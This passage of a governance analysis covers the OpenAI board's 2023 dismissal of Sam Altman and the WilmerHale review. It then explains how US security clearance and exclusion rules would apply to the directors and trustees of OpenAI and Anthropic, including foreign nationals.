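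Sutskever checked very little of what he wrote in the memo. He claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who attributed it to Brad Lightcap, another executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has since said that Altman was not fired but had agreed to give up one of two jobs. A director could have checked the claim by phoning Graham.

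The memo also suggested that the directors speak to particular colleagues. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so, and could not recall the board discussing it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The outside directors may have made enquiries without his knowledge, and they had their own experience of Altman. McCauley testified that they had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them. Murati also testified, from her own experience, that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other.

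The directors discovered another problem by comparing notes. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over it, though McCauley had never said so. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman called his handling of the matter "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. Some of the opposition to Toner was real, as Sutskever testified that he thought it close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish the paper and that he had at one point supported her removal.

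### The breach that the board did hear about

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the incident at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, which cites the New York Times.

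Management told the directors about the breach, but it also judged how serious the breach was. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. They did not tell the public or the FBI. The Times report, published in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), does not explain how they reached their conclusion about the hacker. The directors could have asked what evidence supported it and whether an outside security firm had examined the systems. They could also have asked management to report the breach to the FBI, which might have known whether the same intruder had attacked anyone else.

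The board did receive a different view from Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee who worked on the safety of future AI systems. After the breach, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. No public account describes what the directors did in response. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the ostensible reason was that he had leaked other information, but that the real reason was political. The company said that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

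A link between the board and the government would have been most useful in the case of the breach. But a director with a clearance could have learned little about it from the FBI, because nobody had reported it to the bureau.

### What WilmerHale concluded

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report.

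WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. This counts strongly against the popular story that the directors acted because they had seen an alarming research result. Toner has also rejected that story.

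The finding is compatible with her complaint about safety reviews, though harder to reconcile with it. A board may consider a chief executive unreliable, even in what he says about safety, and dismiss him for it without believing that any particular model is dangerous. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement of November 17 had accurately described their decision and their reasons. In the statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), they said that Altman's lack of candour with the board was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The investigators therefore accepted that the directors had acted over candour, but they did not find, at least in the published summary, that each accusation was true.

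WilmerHale criticized the board for acting on a shortened timetable without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review also found they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

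Altman had made the old board's departure a condition of his return, and he testified that he wanted a new one that "would work with me". Two members of that new board made up the committee that commissioned the review. This does not make the findings wrong, and Toner and McCauley both gave evidence to the investigators. Sutskever also said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. But outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale weighed the evidence on, for example, the three GPT-4 enhancements. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* notes that Toner has criticised the failure to publish the full report. Zilis made a similar complaint at the trial.

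Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of nearly daily contact. That is some evidence of the new board's relationship with him, but little evidence of what he told a different board in 2022. The frequency of contact may matter as much as his attitude. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices only about as often as the board met.

### Why the board could not explain itself

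Altman testified that the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos. By Hagey's account, they did not explain their reasons even to Murati, although they were asking her to run the company and she had supplied much of their evidence. They said little partly to protect her. She soon turned against them, and testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

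While the board stayed silent, others gave their own accounts of what had happened. McCauley said that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". In *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster* (Tong, 2024), Toner gives two reasons why the staff supported Altman: they had heard that OpenAI would collapse without him, and once his return looked likely, they feared retaliation if they did not back him. Toner also said that a company lawyer tried to intimidate her, as reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam* (Robison, 2023).

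Protecting Murati explains only part of the board's silence, because the board could have given examples that did not come from her. Its members knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and Toner had found that management reported three safety approvals for GPT-4 enhancements when there was only one. Disclosing that discrepancy would have exposed no source and revealed very little about the model. Lawyers might still have advised against it, but staff and investors would have had a specific claim to evaluate.

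The directors also seem to have known little about the employees they needed to persuade. Sutskever had worked at OpenAI since its founding, yet he expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's firing. An outside director who heard about the company mainly from Altman and a few unhappy executives had even less chance of predicting that almost the entire staff would revolt.

### Was the board itself to blame?

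There is a good case that the main problem was the directors' own judgement. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, and WilmerHale's criticisms support this view. The directors had weeks to interview witnesses, check documents and prepare an explanation, but they appear to have done too little of each. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors had meant well but made the wrong choice, and that even a justified dismissal would have required a clear explanation to everyone affected.

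The directors' conduct after the dismissal gave critics further grounds for complaint. That weekend the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever, who did not know which side had approached the other first, opposed the idea and said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. That position is defensible in principle for a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure employees deciding whether to leave.

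This explanation fits November 2023 well but the previous year less well, because poor handling of a dismissal cannot explain why directors were not getting information about ChatGPT or the India test. The directors could still be at fault if they had been content to rely on whatever Altman chose to tell them. Mowshowitz says that they had tried for years, without success, to introduce new procedures. If he is right, they saw the problem but could not get management to fix it. The public evidence does not show how hard they tried, or whether they ever used their legal right to inspect documents.

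A more experienced board would probably have investigated properly before acting. It might then have won the argument, or kept Altman on under tighter rules. But it would still have relied on someone telling it about India.

### What vetting would have changed

Security clearances would have made no difference to the three disputes over ChatGPT, the fund and the safety reviews. None of the facts the board lacked is known to have been classified, and nothing public suggests that management held them back because it considered a director a security risk. A background investigation also does not test whether someone can question a chief executive, run an inquiry or explain a decision to 700 anxious employees.

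A check of directors' outside interests would have been more useful, provided it also covered executives on the board. It might have brought up the Startup Fund, and other directors also had interests to examine. Altman testified that he learned in 2022 that Musk was the father of Zilis's children. He kept her on the board, which he called "a close call", partly to stay on good terms with Musk. She resigned in 2023, shortly before Musk announced a competing AI company. D'Angelo had his own AI start-up, Poe, as Fortune (2023) noted when he kept his seat.

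OpenAI's lawyer also suggested a link between Toner and Anthropic. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funding organisation, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The connection is weak, and there is no evidence that it influenced Toner's vote. But if the directors had declared such ties in advance, they could have agreed who should stay out of talks with a competitor before one proposed a merger during the crisis.

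If OpenAI's management had run such checks, it would have had a file on Toner's finances and relationships in October 2023, when, by her account, Altman was trying to push her off the board.

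## Deciding who must be cleared and excluding the rest

A government clearance would have kept Altman from getting Toner's file, but a company cannot get its trustees cleared just by asking. Under the US rules for contractors, certain senior leaders of a cleared company need clearances, and the company must formally exclude its other senior leaders from classified information. These rules apply only to an organisation that has a facility clearance or is seeking one, so the first step is to identify that legal entity.

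### Which company holds the clearance

The rules make up part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations, which contractors call the NISPOM. One provision, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, bars a company from applying for its own facility clearance. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, on the ground that a contract, bid or other agreement requires access to classified information. The sponsored entity can be the main company, a subsidiary or a parent, and officials process each one separately. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this for Pentagon contracts.

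Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that it holds a facility clearance. This is little evidence that they lack one, because a contractor may not use its clearance for advertising or promotion. A contractor may advertise jobs that need a personnel clearance, and these advertisements are the best evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* describes a team that "enables OpenAI's classified and national security work". The manager would run security for intelligence material and for special access programmes, which have tighter controls than ordinary Top Secret work, and would oversee the secure rooms where staff handle this material. The duties in OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* include keeping records in NISS, which DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) describes as the government's system of record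 for facility clearances.

A company that neither had nor expected a facility clearance would have little reason to hire for these jobs. But the advertisements don't name the legal entity. The Pentagon named OpenAI Public Sector LLC as the recipient of a $200 million agreement announced in June 2025, so the clearance may belong to that company and not to OpenAI Group.

The evidence about Anthropic is weaker. In a statement on its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic called itself the first frontier AI company to deploy models in the government's classified networks. Scientific American reported that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform with a security level up to Secret, run by the defence software company Palantir. Anthropic could have done this without a clearance of its own, by supplying only the model while Palantir's staff handled all the classified material. Military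 contracts don't show whether Anthropic has a clearance either, because much Pentagon work is unclassified. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept sued to obtain.

If Anthropic holds a facility clearance, it may be losing its reason to keep it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Department of Defense was fast-tracking the move. The department's manual for granting facility clearances, *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), directs officials to end a clearance, with 30 days' notice, when a contractor has gone 12 months without classified work or access and has no immediate prospect of a classified contract. Unless another agency or contractor needs Anthropic to stay cleared,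 it could lose any clearance from about October 2027, and the government would then have no basis for asking about its trustees until a new sponsor came forward.

Every cleared entity has a list of its key management personnel, so a trustee can ask the company which entities have such a list and who is on each one, instead of relying on job advertisements.

### The people who always need a clearance

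Three officials must have personnel clearances before a company can get its facility clearance. The eCFR's *Procedures* sets out their duties:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the facility, must stay fully informed about its classified operations and cannot pass accountability for them to a subordinate.
- The facility security officer supervises the measures that protect classified information.
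- The insider threat official runs the programme for spotting cleared staff who might misuse their access.

One employee may hold more than one of these posts. All three officials must normally be US citizens. They must also be employees, so being a trustee does not in itself qualify someone for any of the posts. If the main company holds the clearance, the senior management official will most likely be its chief executive, Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic. A cleared subsidiary would have its own senior management official.

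The Defense Department's manual requires officials to clear the chair of a corporation's board to the same level as the company, although the regulation does not mention the chair. If the bylaws rotate the position, officials must also clear every director who could fill it. DCSA (2024) told small businesses in a briefing that when a board has no chair, a majority of its directors need clearances. The briefing cites the manual's paragraph on corporations, but that paragraph does not cover boards without a chair, so the majority rule seems to be the agency's own practice. A board that left the chair empty to avoid one investigation would therefore need several directors investigated.

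The clearance requirement for chairs applies to the chair of the cleared entity's own board. Buddy Shah chairs Anthropic's trust, not the company's board, so it doesn't cover him. At the time of OpenAI's restructuring, Bret Taylor chaired the Foundation's board and also sat on the company's board. He would need a clearance if he chaired the board of whichever entity holds the facility clearance.

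DCSA cannot issue a final facility clearance until all of these people have final personnel clearances at the same level. Its handbook gives a newly sponsored company 20 days to file its legal documents and 45 days to submit the officials' questionnaires, but sets no limit on how long the investigations may take. A chair with a complicated past can delay the company's clearance, though an interim clearance may shorten the wait.

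Trustees can cause a similar delay by using their powers. If Anthropic's trust replaced a director who chaired the board, the next chair would need a clearance. Until it was granted, officials would want confirmation that the new chair was formally excluded from classified information.

### Whether trustees belong on the list

The regulation also requires a company to list as key management personnel anyone with a majority interest in it and any official with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues" affecting its management, operations or classified work. The security agency must agree to the list. For each of these additional people, it may require a clearance or let the company exclude them.

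DCSA expects a corporation to list every director and officer. If OpenAI Group is the cleared entity, its list would include most directors of the OpenAI Foundation, because they also sit on Group's board. Zico Kolter did not sit on Group's board at the restructuring, but he chaired the committee that can halt a release, which gave him more direct authority over operations than most directors have alone.

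Anthropic's trustees are harder to classify. Their right to elect a majority of the board looks like indirect authority to influence management, and their advice on launches is a more immediate influence. But DCSA's handbook treats electing and removing directors as an ordinary shareholder's power, and shareholders do not typically need clearances just because they hold shares. The handbook makes an exception for shareholders with "significant control or authority", and the manual makes a similar one for anyone officials find to be exercising management authority over the facility.

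The manual has instructions for corporations, partnerships, universities, law firms and freight forwarders, but none for a purpose trust that elects a company's directors. When officials encounter a structure the manual doesn't list, they must consult the office of the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security before proceeding. Anthropic should therefore expect officials to consult that office about its trust, and should probably raise the question early.

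An excluded trustee gives up little privacy by being on the list, because there is no background investigation and DCSA does not ask for the trustee's Social Security number. The trustee could also reasonably ask for an unclassified briefing on the results of the company's security self-inspection. Each year the senior management official must certify that the other key management personnel have been briefed on those results, and the regulation makes no exception for excluded people.

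### An exclusion resolution, clause by clause

The regulation supplies the wording for an exclusion resolution, and the company fills in the details. In each clause, the board makes a statement of fact to the government.

The resolution gives each excluded person's name and position. Nuclear regulators have a similar rule for organisations whose classified work they oversee, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Key personnel* covers "regents, or trustees (designated by name)". The rule would apply to an AI company only by analogy, unless the company did classified work under the Commission, but it shows that regulators expected to exclude members of nonprofit boards.

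Because the resolution names people, the company has to amend it whenever the membership changes. Anthropic's turnover in 2026 would have required three new exclusions in ten months.

The board affirms that the trustee "will not require" classified information. This is easy to affirm if it refers only to need to know in the contractor rules' narrow sense, because a trustee does no work on the classified contract. It is harder to affirm for the trustee's whole job, since an intelligence warning could determine what the trustee advises on a limited release. The board should sign this clause only if it has considered such a case and decided that the trustee could manage without the warning.

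The trustee also "will not have" access to classified information and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from it. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so a trustee who could open a classified file has access to it even if they never open it. The company needs separate meetings, minutes and computer systems for classified business, and someone has to check what goes into trustees' papers.

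The exclusion covers only classified information disclosed to that company. For example, the company's resolution would not affect Stubbs's access to any classified information he might lawfully see in his work for JASON. Part 117 also leaves agencies free to give individuals access under their own authority, so an agency that wanted to warn an excluded trustee about a foreign threat could clear and brief that person itself.

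A second version of the wording excludes someone only from information classified above their own clearance. A trustee with a Secret clearance could use it at a company with a Top Secret clearance.

The board must also affirm that the trustee "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" how the company performs its classified contracts. *Key personnel* (1997), the nuclear rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, likewise bars excluded trustees from such positions. An AI company's board would find this affirmation the hardest to make.

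The cleared entity's governing board adopts the exclusion resolution, records it and sends a copy to the security agency. In *Resolution for Exclusion of Certain Directors or Officers*, a model text from when DCSA was called the Defense Security Service, an officer certifies that the board acted at a meeting with a quorum present.

At Anthropic, the company's directors would adopt the exclusion resolution, assuring the government that the trustees, who can dismiss most of those directors, have no power to harm the company's classified work. The procedure does not require the trustees to vote on the resolution, sign it or see it beforehand, so the trust should ask for the right to comment on a draft.

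Section 117.9 still cites paragraph (b)(5)(ii) of section 117.7 for the exclusion procedure, but the procedure is now in paragraph (c)(2).

A company can temporarily exclude someone who needs a clearance and is waiting for one after a change in management, unless that person is the facility security officer or the insider threat official. Another employee with the right clearance must be able to take over the excluded person's security duties, and the agency may limit how long the exclusion lasts.

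The current wording for temporary exclusions omits the statement about the person's position that an older model, *Temporary Exclusion Resolution for KMP*, included. The omission makes sense because a new chair has power over the company while waiting for clearance. A temporary exclusion would also suit a trustee whom the agency had decided to clear.

### How university boards do it

Public universities are the best precedent because their boards consist largely of part-time, usually unpaid outsiders and publish their resolutions. Private research nonprofits such as RAND and MITRE also do classified work, but they don't have to publish their board papers.

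On July 15, 2026, the regents of the University of California, which helps to run the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, excluded six of their members from access to classified information. Their *Resolution to Exclude Regents from Access to Federal Classified Information* (2026) copies the federal wording almost exactly, including the statement that the six hold no position from which they could adversely affect classified contracts. Five of the six were among the 12 regents who voted for it.

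Other University of California regents do need clearances. *Regents Policy 1600* (2012) treats the board's chair, the university's president, the state's governor and lieutenant governor, and several senior officers as key management personnel. Anyone who takes one of these posts without a clearance stays excluded, and may not take part in decisions about protecting classified information, until the clearance arrives. This goes further than the federal wording for temporary exclusions, because it limits what the person may decide as well as what they may read.

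In its *Resolution for Security Clearance Exclusion of Trustees and Officers* (2013), the University of Illinois board listed eight trustees and excluded seven from clearance, including its chair, Christopher Kennedy, and the governor, Pat Quinn. Timothy Koritz was the only trustee to be cleared, along with the president and other officers. According to the university's *Approve Resolution for Security Clearance Exclusion of Trustees and Officers*, it wanted its researchers to have access to classified information at its research park, on government sites and at other contractors' facilities.

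One of the excluded trustees was Patrick Fitzgerald, who as a federal prosecutor had led the investigation into the leak of a CIA officer's identity. He was clearly not excluded over doubts that he could keep a secret. An AI company that excludes a trustee could state publicly that it does not doubt the trustee's discretion, so that nobody mistakes the exclusion for a failed background check.

Illinois might not get the same terms today. Under the Defense Department's 2018 manual, officials are to clear a university board's chair and any member who could stand in for the chair. Under DCSA's looser handbook, a university may be able to exclude some or all of its regents, but "a chairman or quorum" may need clearances.

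Several universities have delegated their boards' duties for classified information to a small cleared group. The University of Alaska did so in 2011, giving them to a "Managerial Group" and excluding named regents. The Kansas regents delegated authority over Top Secret projects to a Security Executive Committee at each of two universities, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Board of Regents resolutions allow continuation of top-secret research at KU, K-State*. The Kansas board must update its resolutions whenever a regent or relevant staff member changes. The universities' leaders also report to the board each year, though one of them warned the regents that they would be amazed at "the lack of concrete content".

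Michigan's version keeps more of the board involved. The University of Michigan's *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access to, Management, Handling, and Protection* (2026) went to the regents in May with a note describing it as a "definitive direction" from DCSA's senior industrial security official in Detroit. It sets up a seven-member committee of the president, the chair and vice chair of the regents, and four research and security officials. All seven need Top Secret clearances, and the committee makes every decision about the security of the university's access to classified information. Any regent without the right clearance is automatically excluded, and the university puts the names on its list of key management personnel instead of in the resolution. An AI company whose trustees change often might prefer this method, if DCSA accepted it.

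These boards show that unpaid overseers can usually avoid a background investigation without their institution losing its clearance. The exceptions are the chair and sometimes a deputy, who may have to undergo one. Exclusion has also remained routine. *Request For Authorization to Exclude Certain Officers and Directors from Personnel Security* (2026) brought a resolution before Montana's regents in the same month as California's.

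### Can a trustee who replaces directors be excluded?

A body that can replace a majority of the board seems unable to sign the clause about a trustee's position if the clause is read literally. Suppose the Pentagon wants Anthropic to drop a limit on how the military uses its models in classified work, and the directors are divided. The trustees could replace a director who favors dropping the limit with one who opposes it. That would affect how the company performs a classified contract, and the Pentagon would very likely call the effect adverse.

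Officials do not seem to read the clause that literally. The University of California's regents appoint its president, yet the board could declare that six regents had no harmful power over classified contracts. DCSA expects in its handbook that most corporations will be able to exclude ordinary directors, although a majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive. One explanation is that the clause concerns each person's position separately, since a single regent or trustee has one vote and cannot remove anybody alone. But this argument is weaker when one resolution excludes every trustee, because together they hold all the trust's power.

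The comparison with universities is also imperfect. Classified research is a small part of what a large university does, and regents have little reason to choose a president for their views on it. An AI company may sell the military much the same model it sells to everyone else, and under NSPM-11 the company could lose all its classified work if a trustee chooses a director who insists on limits.

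DCSA would probably accept the exclusion of Anthropic's trustees if they only elected directors, because that is close to what shareholders do and the company denies that the trustees have any authority over day-to-day management. Their advice on launches is a bigger difficulty, at least when the customer is a military or intelligence agency. If trustees helped decide whether such an agency got a new model, the board could not honestly say that the trustees had no means of affecting classified work.

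The company could make the statement more accurate by limiting what the trustees do. California's rule is a good starting point, because it keeps people without clearances out of decisions about protecting classified information and leaves their other powers alone. Anthropic's trustees could agree to stay out of decisions on who gets access, how staff store classified files and which secure sites the company uses. They should not promise never to replace a director over a classified contract. That promise would satisfy the clause, but the trust would lose its main power on one of the subjects where that power might matter most.

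Kolter's position at OpenAI is harder to fit to the clause. He chairs a committee that has authority over operations because it can stop a release, so he cannot credibly claim to be as remote from operations as a shareholder. If the committee's power extends to models for classified customers, OpenAI would do better to seek a clearance for him, provided that a sponsor agrees he needs access. The alternative is to exclude those models from the committee's authority, which would remove a safeguard that OpenAI agreed on with two attorneys general.

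Whichever course a company takes, it should describe the trustees' powers to DCSA in writing before the board votes. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so a director takes an unnecessary risk by signing the standard wording without mentioning that the excluded people can replace most of the board.

### Excluding a parent organisation

A cleared company's parent must either hold a facility clearance or be formally excluded. Under the Defense Department's manual, officials require exclusion unless the parent has its own reason to see classified information. If they exclude the immediate parent, they also process every company above it for exclusion, except any with an independent need for a clearance.

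The parent and the subsidiary each pass a resolution. The parent's resolution excludes the parent and its officers and authorizes the subsidiary to act independently on certain matters, and the subsidiary's board acknowledges this in its own resolution. The parent also fills in a form about its foreign interests and must report changes that could affect the subsidiary's clearance.

The independence clause has two versions, and the difference matters a great deal for an AI company. In the older model text, *Resolution for Exclusion of Parent Organization*, the subsidiary acts independently in matters related to its "responsibility to safeguard information", and the manual's scope is much the same. The clause in DCSA's 2021 handbook is broader, covering the subsidiary's whole responsibility "to perform on classified contracts", including safeguarding.

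#### The OpenAI Foundation

The regulation defines a parent as an entity that owns at least a majority of another's voting securities. The Foundation's minority stake in OpenAI Group suggests that it is not a parent, but it also appoints every director, and the definition concerns votes rather than financial stake. Whether the Foundation is a parent may depend on whether its appointment rights count as voting securities.

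It probably makes little practical difference. Depending on what the governing documents provide, the manual lets officials require the exclusion of "other business organizations" as well as parent organizations. A body that can dismiss the entire board would be an obvious candidate for exclusion.

The Foundation could easily accept the narrower independence clause because it has no evident need to decide how OpenAI stores classified files. The wider clause would let OpenAI argue that the Safety and Security Committee had no say over a model built for a classified contract. That would be hard to reconcile with the terms that Delaware and California accepted in 2025. OpenAI should ask for the narrower wording, and it may have to notify Delaware's attorney general if DCSA insists on the wider one.

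The two boards also have most of their members in common. The model texts exclude a parent's directors "as such", meaning in their role at the parent, so someone could hold a clearance as a director of OpenAI Group while being excluded as a director of the Foundation. An older model text for the subsidiary, *Subsidiary Board Resolution Noting Parent's Exclusion and Resolution to Exclude Parent Organization*, deals with this by requiring people who sit on both boards to certify that they will not disclose classified information to the parent. The 2021 handbook's version has no such certificate, but OpenAI would be wise to use one.

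A certificate can stop a director from repeating a secret at a Foundation meeting, but it can't stop the secret from influencing the director's vote. A director who learned from a classified briefing that OpenAI's security was poor, for example, would presumably vote with that in mind, and the Foundation's other members would have to weigh the vote without knowing the reason for it.

#### Anthropic's trust

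The trust does not fit the definition of a parent well, because its share has no general vote. The founders' limited liability company comes closest, with a narrow majority of the general vote. DCSA might well ask Anthropic to exclude or clear that company before asking about the trust.

Excluding the trust as an organisation might also be odd, because in traditional trust law a trust is a relationship rather than a legal person, and the trustees hold the property themselves. The standard exclusion wording allows for either an entity or a named official, so naming the trustees individually would be safer. Anthropic could also name the trust, in case DCSA regards it as an organisation in its own right.

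The trust would give up less than the Foundation under a parent's independence clause, because the trust has no power to halt a release. The clause should still state that the trust keeps its right to elect and remove directors. Otherwise, a director facing removal over a classified project could argue that the trust had promised to let the company act independently.

### Putting classified work in a subsidiary

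An AI company can further separate its trustees from classified work by moving that work into a separately cleared subsidiary. The subsidiary would have its own board, senior management official and security staff. The main company would become an excluded parent, with the Foundation or the trust one level above it.

The clause about a trustee's position is easier to sign if a subsidiary does the classified work. Anthropic's trustees would then elect directors of a parent company that had given up authority over that work, or at least over its security. To interfere, the trustees would have to act through two boards.

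The burden falls mostly on the company. Employees of an uncleared entity may not access classified information through that employer, so engineers who need that access would have to work for the subsidiary. The main company's chief executive and directors could not see the classified work in those roles. If the two entities share a building, they can share security services under a written agreement that the agency approves.

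AI adds another weakness, because the subsidiary would depend on its parent for models, which the parent could retrain, delay or refuse to supply. The subsidiary would therefore hardly be independent in performing classified contracts, whatever the resolution states. It could still be independent in protecting the secrets it receives, which is another reason to prefer the narrower wording.

Legal form also affects who must be cleared. DCSA's handbook describes limited liability companies owned and managed by another organisation as "extremely difficult" to assess, because their documents often don't explain how the owner manages them. Officials must also clear any member of such a company, whether a person or another business, that can sign contracts for it. If OpenAI Group is the managing member of OpenAI Public Sector LLC, Group may need a clearance after all. Appointing a board of managers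 with sole power to sign contracts should reduce that risk.

### Company secrets outside the resolution

An exclusion resolution covers classified information but not sensitive company information, and the way a company works can affect which kind it produces. If engineers test a new model's hacking ability using only their own methods, the results belong to the company, and an excluded trustee may read them. If the engineers then repeat the test with details from a classified threat report, and those details appear in the results, they must carry over the report's classification, and the trustee may not read that version. A company that wants to keep its trustees informed should finish and write up its own tests before it adds government material.

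The resolution also creates no duty to keep unclassified information confidential. A trustee excluded from all classified information could still receive an incident report on a personal laptop with no instructions for protecting it. The company needs a separate agreement with the trustees on how they store such papers, whom they may discuss them with and what happens to the papers when they leave. The agreement should also state that exclusion is no reason to withhold unclassified material, since a manager might otherwise use the exclusion as an excuse to withhold a bad test result.

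## What to do about trustees who are foreign nationals

Excluding a trustee from classified information is usually the only option if the trustee is not a US citizen, because the government almost never clears non-citizens, though there are other options for citizens. Exclusion does not settle whether the trustee's vote gives a foreign interest too much influence over a cleared company, or whether export law allows the company to show the trustee unclassified technology. Each set of rules defines a foreigner differently, so a trustee can be foreign under one and not under another.

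| Trustee | Can the government clear them? | Must a cleared company report them as a non-citizen? | Does showing them controlled technology count as an export? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Yes | No | No |
| US citizen with a second citizenship | Yes, after officials weigh the foreign ties | No | No |
| Green card holder (permanent resident) | No, apart from a rare limited permission | Yes | No |
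| Other foreign national | No, apart from the same limited permission | Yes | Yes, with an exception for refugees and people granted asylum |

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the trustee who left to join Anthropic's management, was born in Mexico and later became a US citizen, so none of the restrictions on non-citizens would have applied to him.

### Clearances for non-citizens and dual citizens

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary personnel clearance. Under the rules in the eCFR, contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of work that may involve classified information. The exception is the limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information for a specific government contract. A non-citizen can get one only if they have unique or unusual skills that the contract urgently needs, no US citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily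 available, and a senior official at the contracting agency approves.

Trustees hardly meet these conditions, because they do no work on the contract and a company would struggle to argue that no American could choose its directors. Even if an agency interpreted the rule loosely, the authorization would not cover Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data, intelligence information or anything that officials had not approved for release to the trustee's country. A warning that a foreign group was trying to steal a model would probably count as intelligence information, so the trustee couldn't see it.

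Agencies can brief people directly, outside the contractor rules. But Executive Order 12968 (1995) allows non-citizens only limited access for particular programmes, and only if investigators can properly examine the previous ten years of their lives. Even an honest person may not meet that condition if they spent those years in a country that refuses to cooperate with American investigators.

The citizenship rule also bars foreign trustees from some posts. The chair of a cleared company's board needs a clearance, so a foreign director of OpenAI Group could not chair its board if Group held the facility clearance. If OpenAI wanted the chair of its Safety and Security Committee to see classified material, that chair would also have to be a citizen, though the Foundation could still give a foreign member a seat on the committee.

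A second citizenship alone does not disqualify an American from a security clearance. Under the SEAD 4 guidelines, officials look for a conflict with US interests or an attempt to hide the foreign citizenship, and they separately weigh relatives, property and business abroad. Before these guidelines took effect in 2017, applicants often had to give up a foreign passport. A dual citizen who once held public office in the other country is still likely to face many questions.

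### Whether one foreign trustee puts the company under foreign influence

The US government will not give a company a facility clearance while it is under unresolved foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Any person who is not a US citizen or national counts as a foreign interest.

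A trustee with one vote among four or five cannot direct or decide anything alone. But the definition also mentions foreign governments that could use such power indirectly, including through an ability to "control or influence the election or appointment of one or more members" of the board. Choosing board members is the main job of Anthropic's trust. A foreign trustee who acts independently probably doesn't put the company under FOCI, but one whom a foreign government can influence might.

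Companies disclose foreign ties on a form called SF 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. They must state whether any non-citizens serve as directors, officers, regents or trustees, or in similar posts. They must also disclose any foreign person with power over the election, appointment or tenure of board members. Finally, they must disclose any director or officer, including an American, who holds a position with a foreign organisation or advises one.

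The safer course for Anthropic is to name any foreign trustee and explain how the trust votes. Anthropic could argue that the question about trustees concerns a company's own governing body and not a separate trust that holds one of its shares, but the question about power over board elections plainly concerns what the trust does.

A company can answer "yes" on the form and still pass. Officials decide how much the answer matters by weighing several factors, including the foreign country's record of spying on American targets, the sensitivity of the information involved and any security agreements between the two governments. A Canadian trustee and a Chinese trustee with the same voting rights could therefore get very different responses.

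If officials find FOCI through ownership, they choose from a graded set of remedies:

| Remedy | Typical situation | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | A foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a seat | The board identifies the shareholder, certifies that it will have no access to classified information and renews the assurance every year |
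| Security control agreement | A foreign interest has a right to board representation but does not control the company | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
| Special security agreement | A foreign interest effectively controls the company | The foreign owner may hold only a minority of board seats, and access to the most sensitive categories generally needs a finding that it suits US national security |
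| Proxy agreement or voting trust | A foreign interest owns the company and gives up its votes | Cleared US citizens approved by the government exercise the votes and join the board |

All of these except the board resolution also require a permanent board security committee, an annual compliance report and at least one meeting with officials a year.

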